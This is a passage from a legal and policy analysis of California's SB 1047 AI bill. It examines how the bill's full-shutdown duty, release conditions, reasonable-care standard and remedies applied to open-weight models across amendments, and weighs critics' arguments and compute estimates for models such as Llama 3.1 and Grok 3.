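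The Attorney General could also seek civil penalties, which Andreessen Horowitz puts at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that is $10 million and then $30 million. A court might also have ordered a full shutdown that the developer could not fully carry out. The company's lawyer would probably have advised that it was likely to win, and then asked the legislature to add four words to the definition.

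Brookings reached a similar conclusion about this version. It noted that an unqualified "covered model" would seem to include models that developers had already open-sourced, while the definition of derivatives suggested otherwise, and it rightly accepted that this tension could have caused confusion. Between 20 June and the August amendments, the critics' claim was arguable but weaker than it had been in the spring. Wiener was probably right about what the text meant, but wrong to call it crystal clear.

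### A switch in every model?

Andreessen Horowitz made two other complaints about the shutdown duty, both weaker than its point about the missing limit. One was that every model would need a kill switch, whatever its size, because developers had to have the shutdown capability before training began and the firm thought it "impractical" to know in advance whether a model would be covered.

But under the text of that summer, whether a new model was covered depended on how much computing power its training used and whether that computing cost more than $100 million. A developer has to plan both before training starts. The bill based the cost on market prices at the start of training, as the developer reasonably assessed them. A company that planned to use 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold, could ignore the duty.

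Some cases near the threshold would have been doubtful, such as when a company extended a training run that had gone well. That company could have prepared for a shutdown as a precaution. This problem would have affected a few very large developers, so it is hardly a reason to think that "all models" would have needed a shutdown switch.

The complaint would have been much stronger in April, when the bill still included a performance test based on common benchmarks. Developers often don't know how well a model will do on those benchmarks until they have trained it. The California Legislature deleted the test on 5 June, so most of this difficulty was gone by the time the firm objected in August.

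The other complaint, from Andreessen Horowitz, is that hackers can exploit a kill switch as easily as regulators can use it, much like a backdoor in encryption. The firm argues that developers would therefore have to choose between vulnerable models and large fines.

The argument that an off-switch would give hackers a new way in assumes that the switch is code inside the model, which the June text did not require. A company that hosts its own model can already stop the machines it runs on, and a legal duty to keep that ability need not make the model easier to hack. The comparison with encryption is also loose, because a backdoor in encryption lets an intruder read other people's secrets, while control of an off-switch lets an intruder cause an outage. An outage can be serious if hospitals or power companies depend on the model, but it is a different sort of harm, and hosted services have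 to guard against it with or without SB 1047.

The security complaint depends on Andreessen Horowitz being right that the duty covered copies on other people's computers. If it did, an open-weight developer would have had to put a remote trigger into the published model, and anyone who discovered the trigger could have turned off everybody else's copies. Otherwise, open-weight developers had no reason to build one.

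### August: the limit on both

The August amendments added the words "controlled by a developer" after "a covered model" as well. The shutdown requirement then covered a downloaded file only if a developer controlled it, whether the file was a covered model, a derivative or both. This removed the basis for Andreessen Horowitz's argument, which had depended on one entry in the list having no such limit.

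The change suggests that the earlier wording was worth fixing, but it doesn't prove that the critics were right about the June text. Legislatures often amend a bill just to end an argument, and this amendment did what Wiener said the bill had done all along.

A very determined critic could still have objected that the limit refers to control by "a developer" instead of the more exact "the developer". This is a much smaller version of the spring problem with "a person". Under the bill, a developer is anyone who trains a covered model. If a company publishes its weights and a rival that has trained its own covered model downloads them, the rival's copy is literally under the control of "a developer". That leaves unclear whether the first company must be able to shut down the rival's copy.

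The shutdown requirement almost certainly did not cover copies outside the developer's control. Covering them would have required one company to be able to shut down a model on a competitor's servers, which no one involved in the bill ever proposed. The duty fell on the company that trained the model, and the natural reading is that "control" meant that company's control. A judge in doubt could have consulted the June committee analysis, which by then agreed with the text.

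The bill still did not define "controlled", so people could disagree about whether the word covered copies that a developer could influence but did not run. The student's copy is outside the control of the company that trained the model in any ordinary sense, because the company can't see, reach or stop it. From August onwards, the claim that SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down downloaded copies was wrong.

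## What a developer would have had to be able to shut down

Suppose a California company, Acme, plans to train a model using 2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of $150 million. Under the final text of SB 1047 this is a covered model, so Acme has to be able to carry out a full shutdown. Later it will sell access to the model, share it with a partner and publish the weights. The shutdown duty covers only what Acme controls. That limit is easy to apply to most copies of the model, but not all.

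### Having the capability and having to use it

The California Legislature's enrolled bill required developers to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a covered model. At that point, Acme only has to be able to halt the training run. Once it has a finished model and starts making copies, the yearly re-evaluation means it must be able to stop those too. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, an analysis of a later AI safety bill, also treats the duty as continuing. It contrasts SB 1047, which would have made developers "maintain the technical ability" to shut a model down, with SB 53, which would only have made them disclose whether they retained that ability.

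The enrolled bill doesn't define "promptly" and leaves the shutdown conditions to the developer. The developer would have had to describe these conditions in detail in its written safety protocol, objectively enough for an outsider to check whether it had followed them. A promise to shut down within an hour of discovering that the model had copied itself onto outside machines would have been much better than a promise to shut down "if the model becomes dangerous", which would probably have been too vague.

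The bill did not order a shutdown in any particular situation. But Acme had to ensure that its protocol was "implemented as written", so if the hour passed and the model was still running, Acme would have broken the law by ignoring its own rule. Companies therefore had a reason to write shutdown conditions that would almost never arise. As a partial check, Acme had to publish the protocol (with redactions for trade secrets and the like), and a court deciding whether Acme had taken reasonable care could compare the protocol with those of similar developers.

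Acme might also have had to withdraw the model for a reason its protocol didn't mention. The bill prohibited developers from using a covered model, or making it available, if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If Acme had discovered such a risk after launch, it could not lawfully have kept the public service running. It could still have run the model internally to evaluate it, so the withdrawal would not have been a full shutdown.

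During a shutdown, Acme would have had to consider critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety in the state. If a hospital network relied on Acme's model, for example, Acme might have warned the hospitals first or stopped their copy last. Acme would still have needed the capability to stop that copy, but the clause left Acme to decide how to use it.

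Under the enrolled bill, only a court could have ordered a developer to shut down its model; no state agency would have had that power. The July version would have required the planned Frontier Model Division to issue guidance on what the governor could order in an AI emergency, but the August amendments removed the division from the bill.

### Which copies each version covered

Acme finishes training, and the model spreads:

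- Acme runs it on rented servers, and customers use it through Acme's website.
- Acme's researchers run internal copies.
- A cloud partner runs a copy on its own machines under a negotiated contract and sells access to it.
- Acme uploads the weights to its account on a hosting site, under a standard licence that anyone may accept.
- A stranger downloads the weights and runs them on her own computers.
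- A start-up downloads the weights, fine-tunes them with about 10^24 operations at a cost of about $1 million, and runs the result on a large rented cluster.

The table shows whether Acme would have had to be able to stop each of these under the four definitions of "full shutdown". The columns for the spring and 5 June assume Acme had not qualified for the exemption for models shown to be safe. The entries are interpretations, because no court ruled on these definitions.

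| What Acme might have to stop | February to May | 5 June | 20 June | August and enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training run | Uncertain | Uncertain | Yes | Yes |
| Copies behind Acme's website | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acme's internal copies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The cloud partner's copy | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain: depends on the contract |
| The file in Acme's hosting account | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |
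| The stranger's copy | Uncertain, probably no | No | Uncertain, probably no | No |
| The start-up's copy | Uncertain, probably no | Uncertain, probably no | Uncertain, probably no | No |

The early versions of the bill left it unclear whether a developer had to be able to stop a training run. They defined a full shutdown as stopping the "operation of a covered model" and didn't mention training. One could argue that a half-trained model is not yet a covered model, or that training a model is not the same as operating it. The drafters probably wanted developers to be able to halt training, since they required the shutdown capability before training began. The 20 June text removed the uncertainty by listing training separately.

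Every version of the shutdown requirement covered Acme's website and internal copies. The drafting slip in the enrolled bill, which read literally excludes cheaply fine-tuned copies from the definition of a derivative, probably makes no difference here. If Acme spends $1 million turning its model into a chatbot, the chatbot still counts as a derivative because it is a copy "combined with other software". Acme would not have to delete a backup that it keeps on a disk and never runs, because a full shutdown only requires a model to stop operating.

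It was unclear whether a developer had to be able to shut down a stranger's copy because the spring text used the phrase "a person" and the 20 June text put no limit on "a covered model". For the August text, the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* says that once a developer has released the weights, "copies of that model used by other people are not controlled by the developer". The summary has no legal force, but on this point it follows the ordinary meaning of the text.

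The start-up's copy is a slightly harder case than the stranger's under the California Legislature's 5 June text. That version covered machines belonging to operators of large computing clusters, and the start-up rents one. The exception for standard licences probably exempts the copy, but it refers only to "a covered model", while the main definition also mentions "derivative models". A critic could argue that the start-up's fine-tuned version fell outside the exception because it was a derivative. This would be strange, because the start-up received the model under the same licence as everyone else.

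If the start-up instead spends $30 million on a much larger training run of 4 × 10^25 operations, it exceeds both fine-tuning thresholds in the August text. It has then made a new covered model and become a developer itself, so it needs its own shutdown capability for the copies it controls. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in June that responsibility for the model "switches over" to whoever did the fine-tuning. Under the 5 June text, the threshold was 25 percent of the original computing power, or 5 × 10^25 operations for Acme's model, so the start-up's version would still have been a derivative of Acme's.

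### Hard cases: what counts as control

The enrolled bill doesn't define "controlled", so any test for it is an interpretation. A sensible test is whether Acme can promptly stop a copy by its own decision, either directly or through someone who has to obey it. This fits the purpose of the duty, because Acme couldn't rely on being able to shut down a copy if doing so depended on a third party's goodwill.

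**Rented computers.** Acme's website runs on servers that belong to a cloud company. Unlike the first two definitions, the last two don't mention rented machines, but they hardly need to, because Acme decides what runs on the servers it rents and can stop the model without asking permission. Many developers rent their computers, and it would be odd if that let them escape the duty.

**The partner's copy.** The cloud partner owns the machines and deals with the customers, so it can physically stop the model. Whether Acme also controls the copy depends on their contract. A court would probably find control if Acme can require the partner to stop at once or has a technical means of cutting the copy off, but probably not if Acme can only decline to renew the contract next year.

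The enrolled bill would therefore have given Acme an incentive to give up the right to stop the partner's copy, because doing so could have reduced its own shutdown duty. But Acme would still have owed reasonable care over the copy, and the bill would have voided contract terms that tried to shift liability for a violation onto users. A court could also have held both companies responsible if Acme had set up the partner as an affiliate purposely and unreasonably to avoid liability. A careful lawyer would have advised Acme to write into the contract a right to stop the copy immediately, and to accept that the copy was covered.

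The bill's requirements didn't apply where they would "strictly conflict" with the terms of a contract with the federal government. If the partner were a federal agency whose contract forbade Acme to switch the model off, the shutdown duty would not have covered that copy.

**The hosting site.** Acme controls its account and can remove the model file in a few minutes. The bill defined a full shutdown as "the cessation of operation". On a literal reading, Acme can leave the file up, because a file that is only available for download isn't operating. A judge might have read the definition more broadly, thinking it absurd for a company to announce a full shutdown while still handing out copies. Acme can comply on either reading, so the ambiguity matters little to it. If the site also runs the model for visitors and Acme can turn that feature off, the case that a full shutdown includes this copy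 is much stronger.

Open-weight licences sometimes allow the developer to withdraw permission from users who break the terms. Ending the stranger's licence would give Acme a legal claim against her, but it would not stop her computer. A critic could compare the licence with the partner's contract and argue that Acme controls every copy whose licence it can end. But Acme knows who its partner is and can telephone it, whereas it does not know who the stranger is, and she may never see a notice. If a right to sue counted as control, the words "controlled by a developer" would exclude very little, and the August amendment would have been almost pointless.

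Publishing the weights also makes a shutdown less useful, even for copies that Acme does control. If Acme orders its partner to stop, the partner can comply and then, unless the contract forbids it, download the public weights and start again the same day. Acme would not control that new copy, just as it does not control the stranger's. So an open-weight developer could comply with the duty fairly easily, but its shutdown would protect the public much less than a shutdown of a closed model.

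### The separate duty on cloud companies

SB 1047 would also have placed a shutdown duty on operators of large computing clusters, mostly cloud companies. They would have had to know who their biggest customers were, assess whether those customers meant to train a covered model, and be able to shut down "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control". The words "under the customer's control" first appeared in the July text. The 5 June version required operators to be able to carry out a full shutdown "in the event of an emergency".

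This duty could have affected someone running downloaded weights. It applied to "models" in general, regardless of whether the customer's model was a covered model, a derivative or something else, and regardless of where the customer got it. If the start-up became popular and rented a huge number of machines to serve Acme's model to the public, its cloud company would have had to be able to switch those machines off.

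The duty applied only when a customer used computing resources "sufficient to train a covered model". The smallest cluster the bill covered would need about 12 days at its theoretical top speed to reach 10^26 operations. The start-up's fine-tuning would take less than three hours, so the job alone would probably not have triggered the duty.

The phrase "sufficient to train" is vague because it includes no time limit, and even a single good chip could perform 10^26 operations in a few thousand years. The drafters presumably meant customers who rent about as much computing power as a frontier training run uses. That would include a few very large businesses running downloaded models and almost no hobbyists. The stranger isn't affected, because she uses her own computers and so isn't anyone's customer, and her machines are far too small to count as a cluster.

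This duty barely supports the claim that SB 1047 banned open weights, even though it could reach a downloaded copy. It fell on the cloud company, so Acme would not have breached it by publishing the model. It was also not hard to meet, since a company that rents out machines can normally turn them off, for instance when a customer stops paying. The enrolled bill only required the cloud company to have this capability and never specified when to use it. If the company did cut off the start-up, the start-up could take its file to another provider.

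A cloud company that failed in this duty would have faced a penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, capped at $10 million for related violations.

### What a court could have ordered

Under the enrolled bill, a court could probably have ordered Acme to shut down its model, although the enforcement section mentions neither shutdown nor deletion. That section allowed the Attorney General to seek damages, an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something), and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate". These remedies would readily cover an order to stop running a dangerous model. They might also cover an order to delete the weights, but deletion is more drastic and harder to reverse, so a judge would have needed a better reason to order it.

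The California Legislature's July text still included the powers of shutdown and deletion, but only for a model that had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. The law firm Foley (2024) listed both powers in its summary of the July remedies but left out this condition, which makes them look broader than they were.

The August amendments removed both the explicit references and the condition. Calvin explained that the changes were meant to bring the bill closer to existing California law, under which courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. He called that bar "high but reachable when truly necessary".

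Courts could now issue orders without harm or an imminent threat, but they could impose fines only if there was one or the other. The July text had allowed a civil penalty for any violation from 2026 onwards, even if no one was harmed. Under that text, Acme could have owed up to $15 million for failing to build a shutdown capability, at the maximum rate of 10 percent, and up to $45 million for a later violation, at 30 percent.

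The enrolled bill kept the same percentages but allowed these fines only for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat. If an auditor had found in 2026 that Acme couldn't stop the copies of the model running on its own website, and no harm had occurred yet, the Attorney General could have asked a court to make Acme fix the problem. The Attorney General could not have fined Acme unless the failure itself posed an imminent threat. If hackers had then used the model to damage a water system while Acme struggled to turn it off, Acme would have faced the fine and possibly damages.

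The Attorney General could also have sought "declaratory relief", a court ruling on what the law requires. This would have been a sensible way to find out what "controlled" meant in a case like Acme's partner's, but the bill didn't give developers the same right to seek a ruling.

A court could have done very little about released copies. It could have ordered Acme to shut down its own service, enforce any rights it had against its partner and take the weights off the hosting site. It could not have used SB 1047 against the stranger or the start-up, because the bill imposed no duties on people who only ran or lightly fine-tuned someone else's model. Other laws would still have applied, so the police could have arrested a person who used the model for a cyberattack and seized the computers.

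An order to delete Acme's own copies would not have changed this. If the stranger had shared the weights, Acme's engineers could have downloaded a new copy.

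## Other duties that could have discouraged open-weight releases

Under the final text, Acme could have published its weights without needing to be able to shut down copies that other people ran. But it would first have had to determine whether other parts of SB 1047 allowed it to publish. Critics had a better case against those parts than against the shutdown requirement, because the drafters had not limited these other duties to copies under Acme's control.

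### The conditions for release

The enrolled version of SB 1047 set four main conditions for releasing a covered model. They applied both to companies that sold access through a website and to companies that published weights.

1. The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.
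2. It had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place against such harm.
3. It had to take reasonable care to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace the model's actions, and any critical harm they led to, back to the model.
4. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

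The last three conditions also covered derivatives, including those made by other people. The bill's rules on cybersecurity and incident reports mention only derivatives "controlled by the developer", and its shutdown definition has a similar limit. The conditions for release have no such limit. This difference looks deliberate, because the limit would have let a developer ignore anything others might do with its published weights.

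Suppose Acme trains its model to refuse requests for help with attacking a water system. Even if it keeps the model on its own servers, it has to consider whether users can get around the refusals with prompts, and if it publishes the weights, it also has to consider copies that someone has modified to stop refusing. The bill would have required Acme's written safety protocol to explain how its tests dealt with later modifications, and it expressly defined modifications to include removing safeguards.

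The bill's definition of a derivative mistakenly left out cheaply fine-tuned copies, and this error matters more here than it did for shutdown. Read literally, the definition meant Acme owed no specific care over the modifications that worried critics most. A court would have been very unlikely to accept that reading, because it would make Acme responsible for a $20 million adaptation of its model but not for a $200 one.

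### Who was responsible for a fine-tuned copy

A company whose fine-tuning passed both of the bill's thresholds, 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million in cost, was responsible for meeting the conditions for release. Otherwise, the original developer remained responsible.

In *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who supported the bill, gives $10 million as the dividing line in his short summary of the August text and adds the computing condition further down. In 2024 the computing condition was the harder of the two to meet. Since 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million, 3 × 10^25 would have cost about $30 million. A start-up that spent $25 million fine-tuning Acme's model would therefore still have produced a derivative of Acme's. Mowshowitz expected computing to become cheap enough by 2027 to make the dollar condition the harder one to meet.

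Acme's responsibility for a derivative meant that it had to take reasonable care, before release, over what other people might make from the model. This did not make Acme liable for whatever the derivative's new owner did. Even above the threshold, Acme's protocol had to address the possibility that someone could use its model to create another covered model in a dangerous way.

Still, the threshold helped open-weight developers. Brookings points out that under the 16 May text, one company could have altered another's model indefinitely without taking over the liability.

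Open-source licences commonly disclaim all liability for what the software does, but this would not have protected Acme, because the bill voided such disclaimers. The Attorney General, who would have brought the case, would not have been a party to the licence anyway.

### The lawyer's advice

In July 2024, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* that legal caution could discourage open-weight releases. Meta had just published Llama 3.1, whose largest version was the most powerful open-weight model at the time. Lee describes the shutdown duty as covering only the copies that Meta controlled, so his argument doesn't depend on that duty.

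Lee based his argument on the summer 2024 version of the bill, which required a safety protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that neither the model nor its derivatives would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Meta trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, but it probably can't stop someone who has downloaded a model from undoing that training. Meta might therefore have had to vouch for versions of its model that it had never seen and could not prevent. Lee thought the only way to comply might be not to publish the model.

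Lee argued that big companies and their lawyers are cautious, without claiming that a court would certainly have found publication unlawful. If some readings of a law involve millions of dollars of liability, a good lawyer tells the client to play it safe. For Meta, that would have meant publishing only models below the bill's thresholds. Lee feared that the market would then split between stronger proprietary models and much weaker open ones. Start-ups would suffer most, since many can't afford to train their own models and build on open-weight ones instead.

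Lee quotes Mowshowitz's answer to this concern, "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped." In his guide, Mowshowitz argues that the bill blocks a release only if the model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophe and the company can't reduce that risk by taking reasonable care. He thinks a company in that position shouldn't publish, with or without SB 1047. He adds that if the rule affects open models more than closed ones, it does so only to the extent that open models are more dangerous.

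Lee accepts this logic for risks to human survival but not for more ordinary ones. He writes that no truck manufacturer could certify that its trucks will never be turned into bombs, yet it would be crazy to ban trucks. A future language model might help with a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage while also helping many more people find and repair weaknesses in their systems. Lee wasn't sure that Meta could have defended itself in court by pointing to those benefits.

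Mowshowitz's reply works for a model that is too dangerous to publish, but not for a safe enough model whose developer can't predict what a jury will decide. In the second case, the bill might stop a release that should have gone ahead, and the lawyers' decision to stop it would not be evidence that the model was dangerous. But Lee may overrate the lawyers' influence. Meta could already have faced negligence claims over Llama 3.1 and published it anyway, so legal uncertainty does not always outweigh a strong business reason to publish. We can only guess from the bill's text how often legal uncertainty would have prevented releases under SB 1047, because that depends on how companies would have behaved.

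### Tracing harm back to a model

The duty to make a model's actions traceable looks especially hard for open-weight developers to meet, because they have no records of what copies on other people's machines did or for whom. A company that hosts its model can keep those records.

Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, an image-generation company that publishes open models, made this objection in a Tech Policy Press article, *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* (2024). He argued that tracing actions back to a model requires a degree of surveillance that is incompatible with open release. People choose open models partly so that they can build tools without exposing private data to a third party. Brooks compared the duty to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write.

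Brooks quotes the words "accurately and reliably" but leaves out the two qualifications next to them. The developer had to take only reasonable care, and only to the extent reasonably possible. Mowshowitz makes the same point about the standard and contrasts it with AB 3211, another California bill of that year, which he says called for watermarks that were 99 percent reliable.

The paper company comparison is also inexact. The bill required that an action or harm be traceable to the model, not that the user be identified or everything they do be recorded. A closer comparison is a manufacturer that marks its paper so that investigators can tell where the paper in a ransom note came from. An open-weight developer could try something similar by building a recognizable pattern into the model's output. Users might be able to remove the pattern, but the duty did not require it to be impossible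 to remove.

Brooks could still have argued that the duty favoured closed models. A lawyer suing Acme might say that reliable attribution was possible, since Acme could have hosted the model and kept logs. Whether that argument succeeds depends on whether a court asks only what Acme could have done after deciding to publish, or also requires Acme to justify that decision. The same uncertainty affects the duty over safeguards.

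The cybersecurity rule, the other main rule Brooks criticized, probably added little to the burden of open release. He described it as requiring developers to prevent the misuse or modification of their models, which is nearly impossible once the weights are public. But the rule required "reasonable" protections, and it covered derivatives only if the developer controlled them, which excluded downloaded copies.

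Brooks was less careful about the size of the burden. He wrote that developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could use a model to cause $500 million of economic losses, even after $10 million of modification. The bill required no such guarantee, and it counted economic losses only if they came from one of its critical harms. If anything, his $10 million figure was too low, because at 2024 prices the original developer could have remained responsible for a modification costing nearly $30 million.

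### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

The August amendments weakened Lee's argument by replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Reasonable care, the ordinary test for negligence in American law, is the caution a sensible person would use in the circumstances. A developer would have had to take sensible precautions against the risk that derivatives were unsafe, rather than provide assurance that they were safe.

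The old standard did not demand certainty, but Brookings thinks it probably required more care than the new one. Courts also know the new standard much better, after hundreds of years of precedent. So the amendment probably made the bill less strict and more predictable, and each change would have made it a little easier for a lawyer to approve a release. The same set of amendments also removed the penalty of perjury for false statements to the state and narrowed the use of fines.

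The change also partly answers Lee's question about benefits. Mowshowitz says that reasonable care balances costs against benefits, unlike the rule in nuclear power, which he describes as demanding as much safety as is reasonably achievable. Negligence cases commonly weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. The bill's list of relevant considerations covers the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer followed it, how it compares with similar developers' protocols, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks. It doesn't mention the benefits of a release. The list doesn't rule out other considerations, so Meta could have raised the benefits, but it couldn't have been sure how much weight they would carry.

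The comparison with similar developers might have counted against a developer that released its weights. A jury could have compared Acme's protocol with that of a rival that keeps its model on its own servers, where users can't simply delete the safeguards.

Suppose that people could remove any safeguard Acme built once the model was published. Acme might argue that it took reasonable care by using the best safeguards that open release allows. The Attorney General might answer that a careful company would have kept the model in-house. The fourth condition, which barred Acme from publishing if the remaining risk was unreasonable, suggests how a court could have decided. The decision would have depended mainly on how dangerous the model was without its safeguards. Acme would have had a good case for publishing if experts had removed the model's refusals and found it was still of little use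 for weapons or attacks on infrastructure, but almost no case if the stripped model could have helped an amateur make a biological weapon.

People can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public, and Brookings noted in 2024 that they could do so quickly and cheaply. More durable safeguards would therefore have made it easier to publish lawfully. *Open Technical Problems* found that users can easily disable protective tools shipped with the weights, so those tools would not have helped. Researchers have also tried leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This is more promising than training the model to refuse, but a developer would still have had to test how easily further training could supply the missing knowledge.

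### Did negligence law already require this?

Defenders of the bill also answered critics by pointing to existing law. As Brookings noted, developers already owed reasonable care under tort law, which lets people sue over harm that others wrongly cause them. Mowshowitz argues that the bill could hardly threaten open models if everything it forbade was already unlawful, and that any company plan that depended on taking less than reasonable care was unlawful before the bill.

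This is a good reply to the claim that the bill would have ended open-weight AI. It is less good as a reply to the claim that the bill would have discouraged it, because SB 1047 added several things to existing law. Mowshowitz lists some of them himself:

- The Attorney General could sue and seek fines.
- A company's safety protocol and audits would be public, so injured people could more easily show that it had been careless.
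- Developers would clearly be responsible for derivatives, which he thinks was already true but not beyond argument.

The bill also prohibited unreasonably risky releases even if no one had yet been harmed, whereas a negligence claim normally requires an injury. And in 2024 it was far from settled how a court would treat a developer if a stranger modified its published model and used it to commit a crime. Defendants in such cases often argue that the criminal, not the manufacturer, caused the harm. SB 1047 would have weakened that argument by requiring developers to consider what other people might do with their models.

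If supporters justify the bill by saying it would have made careless companies behave better, they can't easily deny that it would also have put some extra pressure on companies that were unsure whether they were being careless. For most open-weight developers, though, that pressure would have been much smaller than the word "ban" implies.

### Dean Ball on the amended bill

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, had opposed the bill since its introduction. He welcomed the idea of a compromise in August but thought the result still left open models in "a kind of purgatory". He argues in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that the bill would make open-source AI difficult or impossible at the future frontier, though he accepts that it did not do so at the frontier at the time.

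Ball's main complaint is that the duties were unclear. A developer would have to take reasonable care over versions of its model that strangers had fine-tuned, and a jury would decide afterwards what reasonable care had required. The AI company Anthropic had proposed amendments that, as Ball read them, would have made a developer's liability depend largely on whether its safety plan was weaker than its peers' plans. The final bill made the plan only one consideration among several. Ball feared that the result, especially for open developers, would be "in essence, strict liability", which means having to pay for harm however careful you were.

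The bill's text doesn't support this. A developer that took reasonable care would have met the standard, whatever happened later. Ball's underlying fear is that after a disaster with mass casualties, jurors may find it hard to believe that a company that gave away the model had been careful enough. That worry is reasonable, but it applies to negligence law generally. SB 1047 would at least have let a careful company point to a published plan and an outside audit.

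Ball also objects to the yearly statement to the Attorney General, in which developers would have had to assess the risk that following their safety protocol might not prevent critical harm. For an open-weight developer, he says, this amounts to forcing it to admit in writing that its models are less secure than closed ones, and others would use the admission against it. He is probably right that opponents in court would have quoted it. But closed developers would have had to describe their own weaknesses too, and an honest statement might have helped a developer, because courts would have had to consider how well it had documented its risks.

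Some safeguards might also make a model worse at useful tasks. Ball complains that the bill doesn't recognize such trade-offs, and it indeed never mentions them. If Mowshowitz is right about reasonable care, a court could still have considered them, but a developer would have had to choose its safeguards without knowing how the court would weigh them.

Ball and Mowshowitz agree about more than their tone suggests. Ball concedes that if AI became so dangerous that releasing it without extensive testing was irresponsible, something like the amended bill would be among the lightest ways to deal with the danger. He doesn't think AI had become that dangerous by August 2024, and he wants policy to respond to known facts. Mowshowitz thinks that waiting for proof means acting too late, a disagreement that better drafting would not have settled.

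### Harms that did not count

SB 1047 would also have excluded some of the harms critics had in mind. Ball says people can get nearly any current model to provide "precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and he treats this as a critical harm. Under the bill, the instructions would have counted only if an attack followed and did damage on the scale of a critical harm.

Even then, the exclusion for publicly available information could have applied. If a terrorist had used Acme's model to look up information found in any good chemistry textbook, Acme would not have been responsible for the resulting harm. This exclusion would have helped open-weight developers, since it covered information from modified copies as well as from the original model.

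Under this exclusion, the other source of the information could not be a covered model or a derivative of one, so Acme could not have defended itself by showing that a rival's large model gave the same answer. The exclusion also covered only information. A model that carried out an attack itself, or wrote working attack software for a particular target, would have done more than repeat information available elsewhere. Mowshowitz describes the exclusion too broadly when he says that a model can't have materially enabled a harm if people had other means of causing it.

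Under another exclusion, harm did not count if a criminal had built Acme's model into a larger program and the model did not materially contribute to the program's ability to do harm.

The last exclusion removed harms that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model had not caused or materially enabled. Because this list includes release, the exclusion would not have helped Acme if publishing the weights had made an attack possible, however careful Acme had been. Acme's protection would have come from the duty itself, which it would have fulfilled by taking reasonable care. Mowshowitz reads the exclusion as requiring the harm to result from the developer's failure to take care, which differs slightly from its wording. The exclusions therefore removed many minor or remote connections between a model and a disaster, but not the case that open-weight developers worried about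 most.

### Which open-weight models would have been large enough

None of these duties applied to a model below the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. A standard rule of thumb shows how far a model is from the first of these:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model's parameters are mostly its weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from, usually words or parts of words. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

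The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule therefore gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which matches the figure that Lee attributes to Meta. That is 38 percent of the threshold, and the computing would have cost around $38 million at 2024 prices. To pass 10^26 operations, Meta would have had to train a model of the same size on more than 41 trillion tokens.

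Many newer open-weight models use a design called mixture of experts, in which the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Only these active parameters count in the formula. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), a report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, lists 1 trillion total parameters, 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3 percent of the threshold. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 9.3 × 10^25 and make the model look almost large enough for the bill to cover.

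The table also includes estimates from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the computing power used in training. The figure for Kimi K2 comes from the formula.

| Model | Public weights | Estimated training operations | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
| Grok 2 | Yes | 3.0 × 10^25 | 30% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Yes | 5.8 × 10^24 | 6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 4.9 × 10^24 | 5% |
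| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Yes | 4.2 × 10^24 | 4% |
| Kimi K2 | Yes | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3% |
| Grok 3 | Promised by xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460% |

Grok 3 is the clearest candidate for an open-weight model that SB 1047 would have covered. On Epoch's list of very large models, which runs to mid-2025, only Grok 3 and Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4 have estimated training compute above 10^26 operations. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published the weights of Grok 2, and The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that Musk promised Grok 3's weights would follow in about six months. He repeated the promise in February 2026, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026).

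At 2024 prices, training Grok 3 would have cost about $460 million, so the model would have exceeded the bill's dollar threshold even if computing had cost only a quarter as much. Exceeding the threshold would not have made it unlawful to publish the model's weights. By February 2026, the public had been using the hosted model for about a year, which would have given xAI plenty of evidence about its capabilities. But xAI would still have had to test how dangerous the model was without its safeguards, because use through a website doesn't fully show this.

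Nobody outside Moonshot can be sure whether its later model, Kimi K3, reached 10^26 operations, because no estimate of its total has been published. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) called it the largest open-weight language model available in July 2026. Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active. By the formula, K3 would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, ten times as many as Kimi K2. That seems unlikely, but the formula leaves out some of the computing now used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

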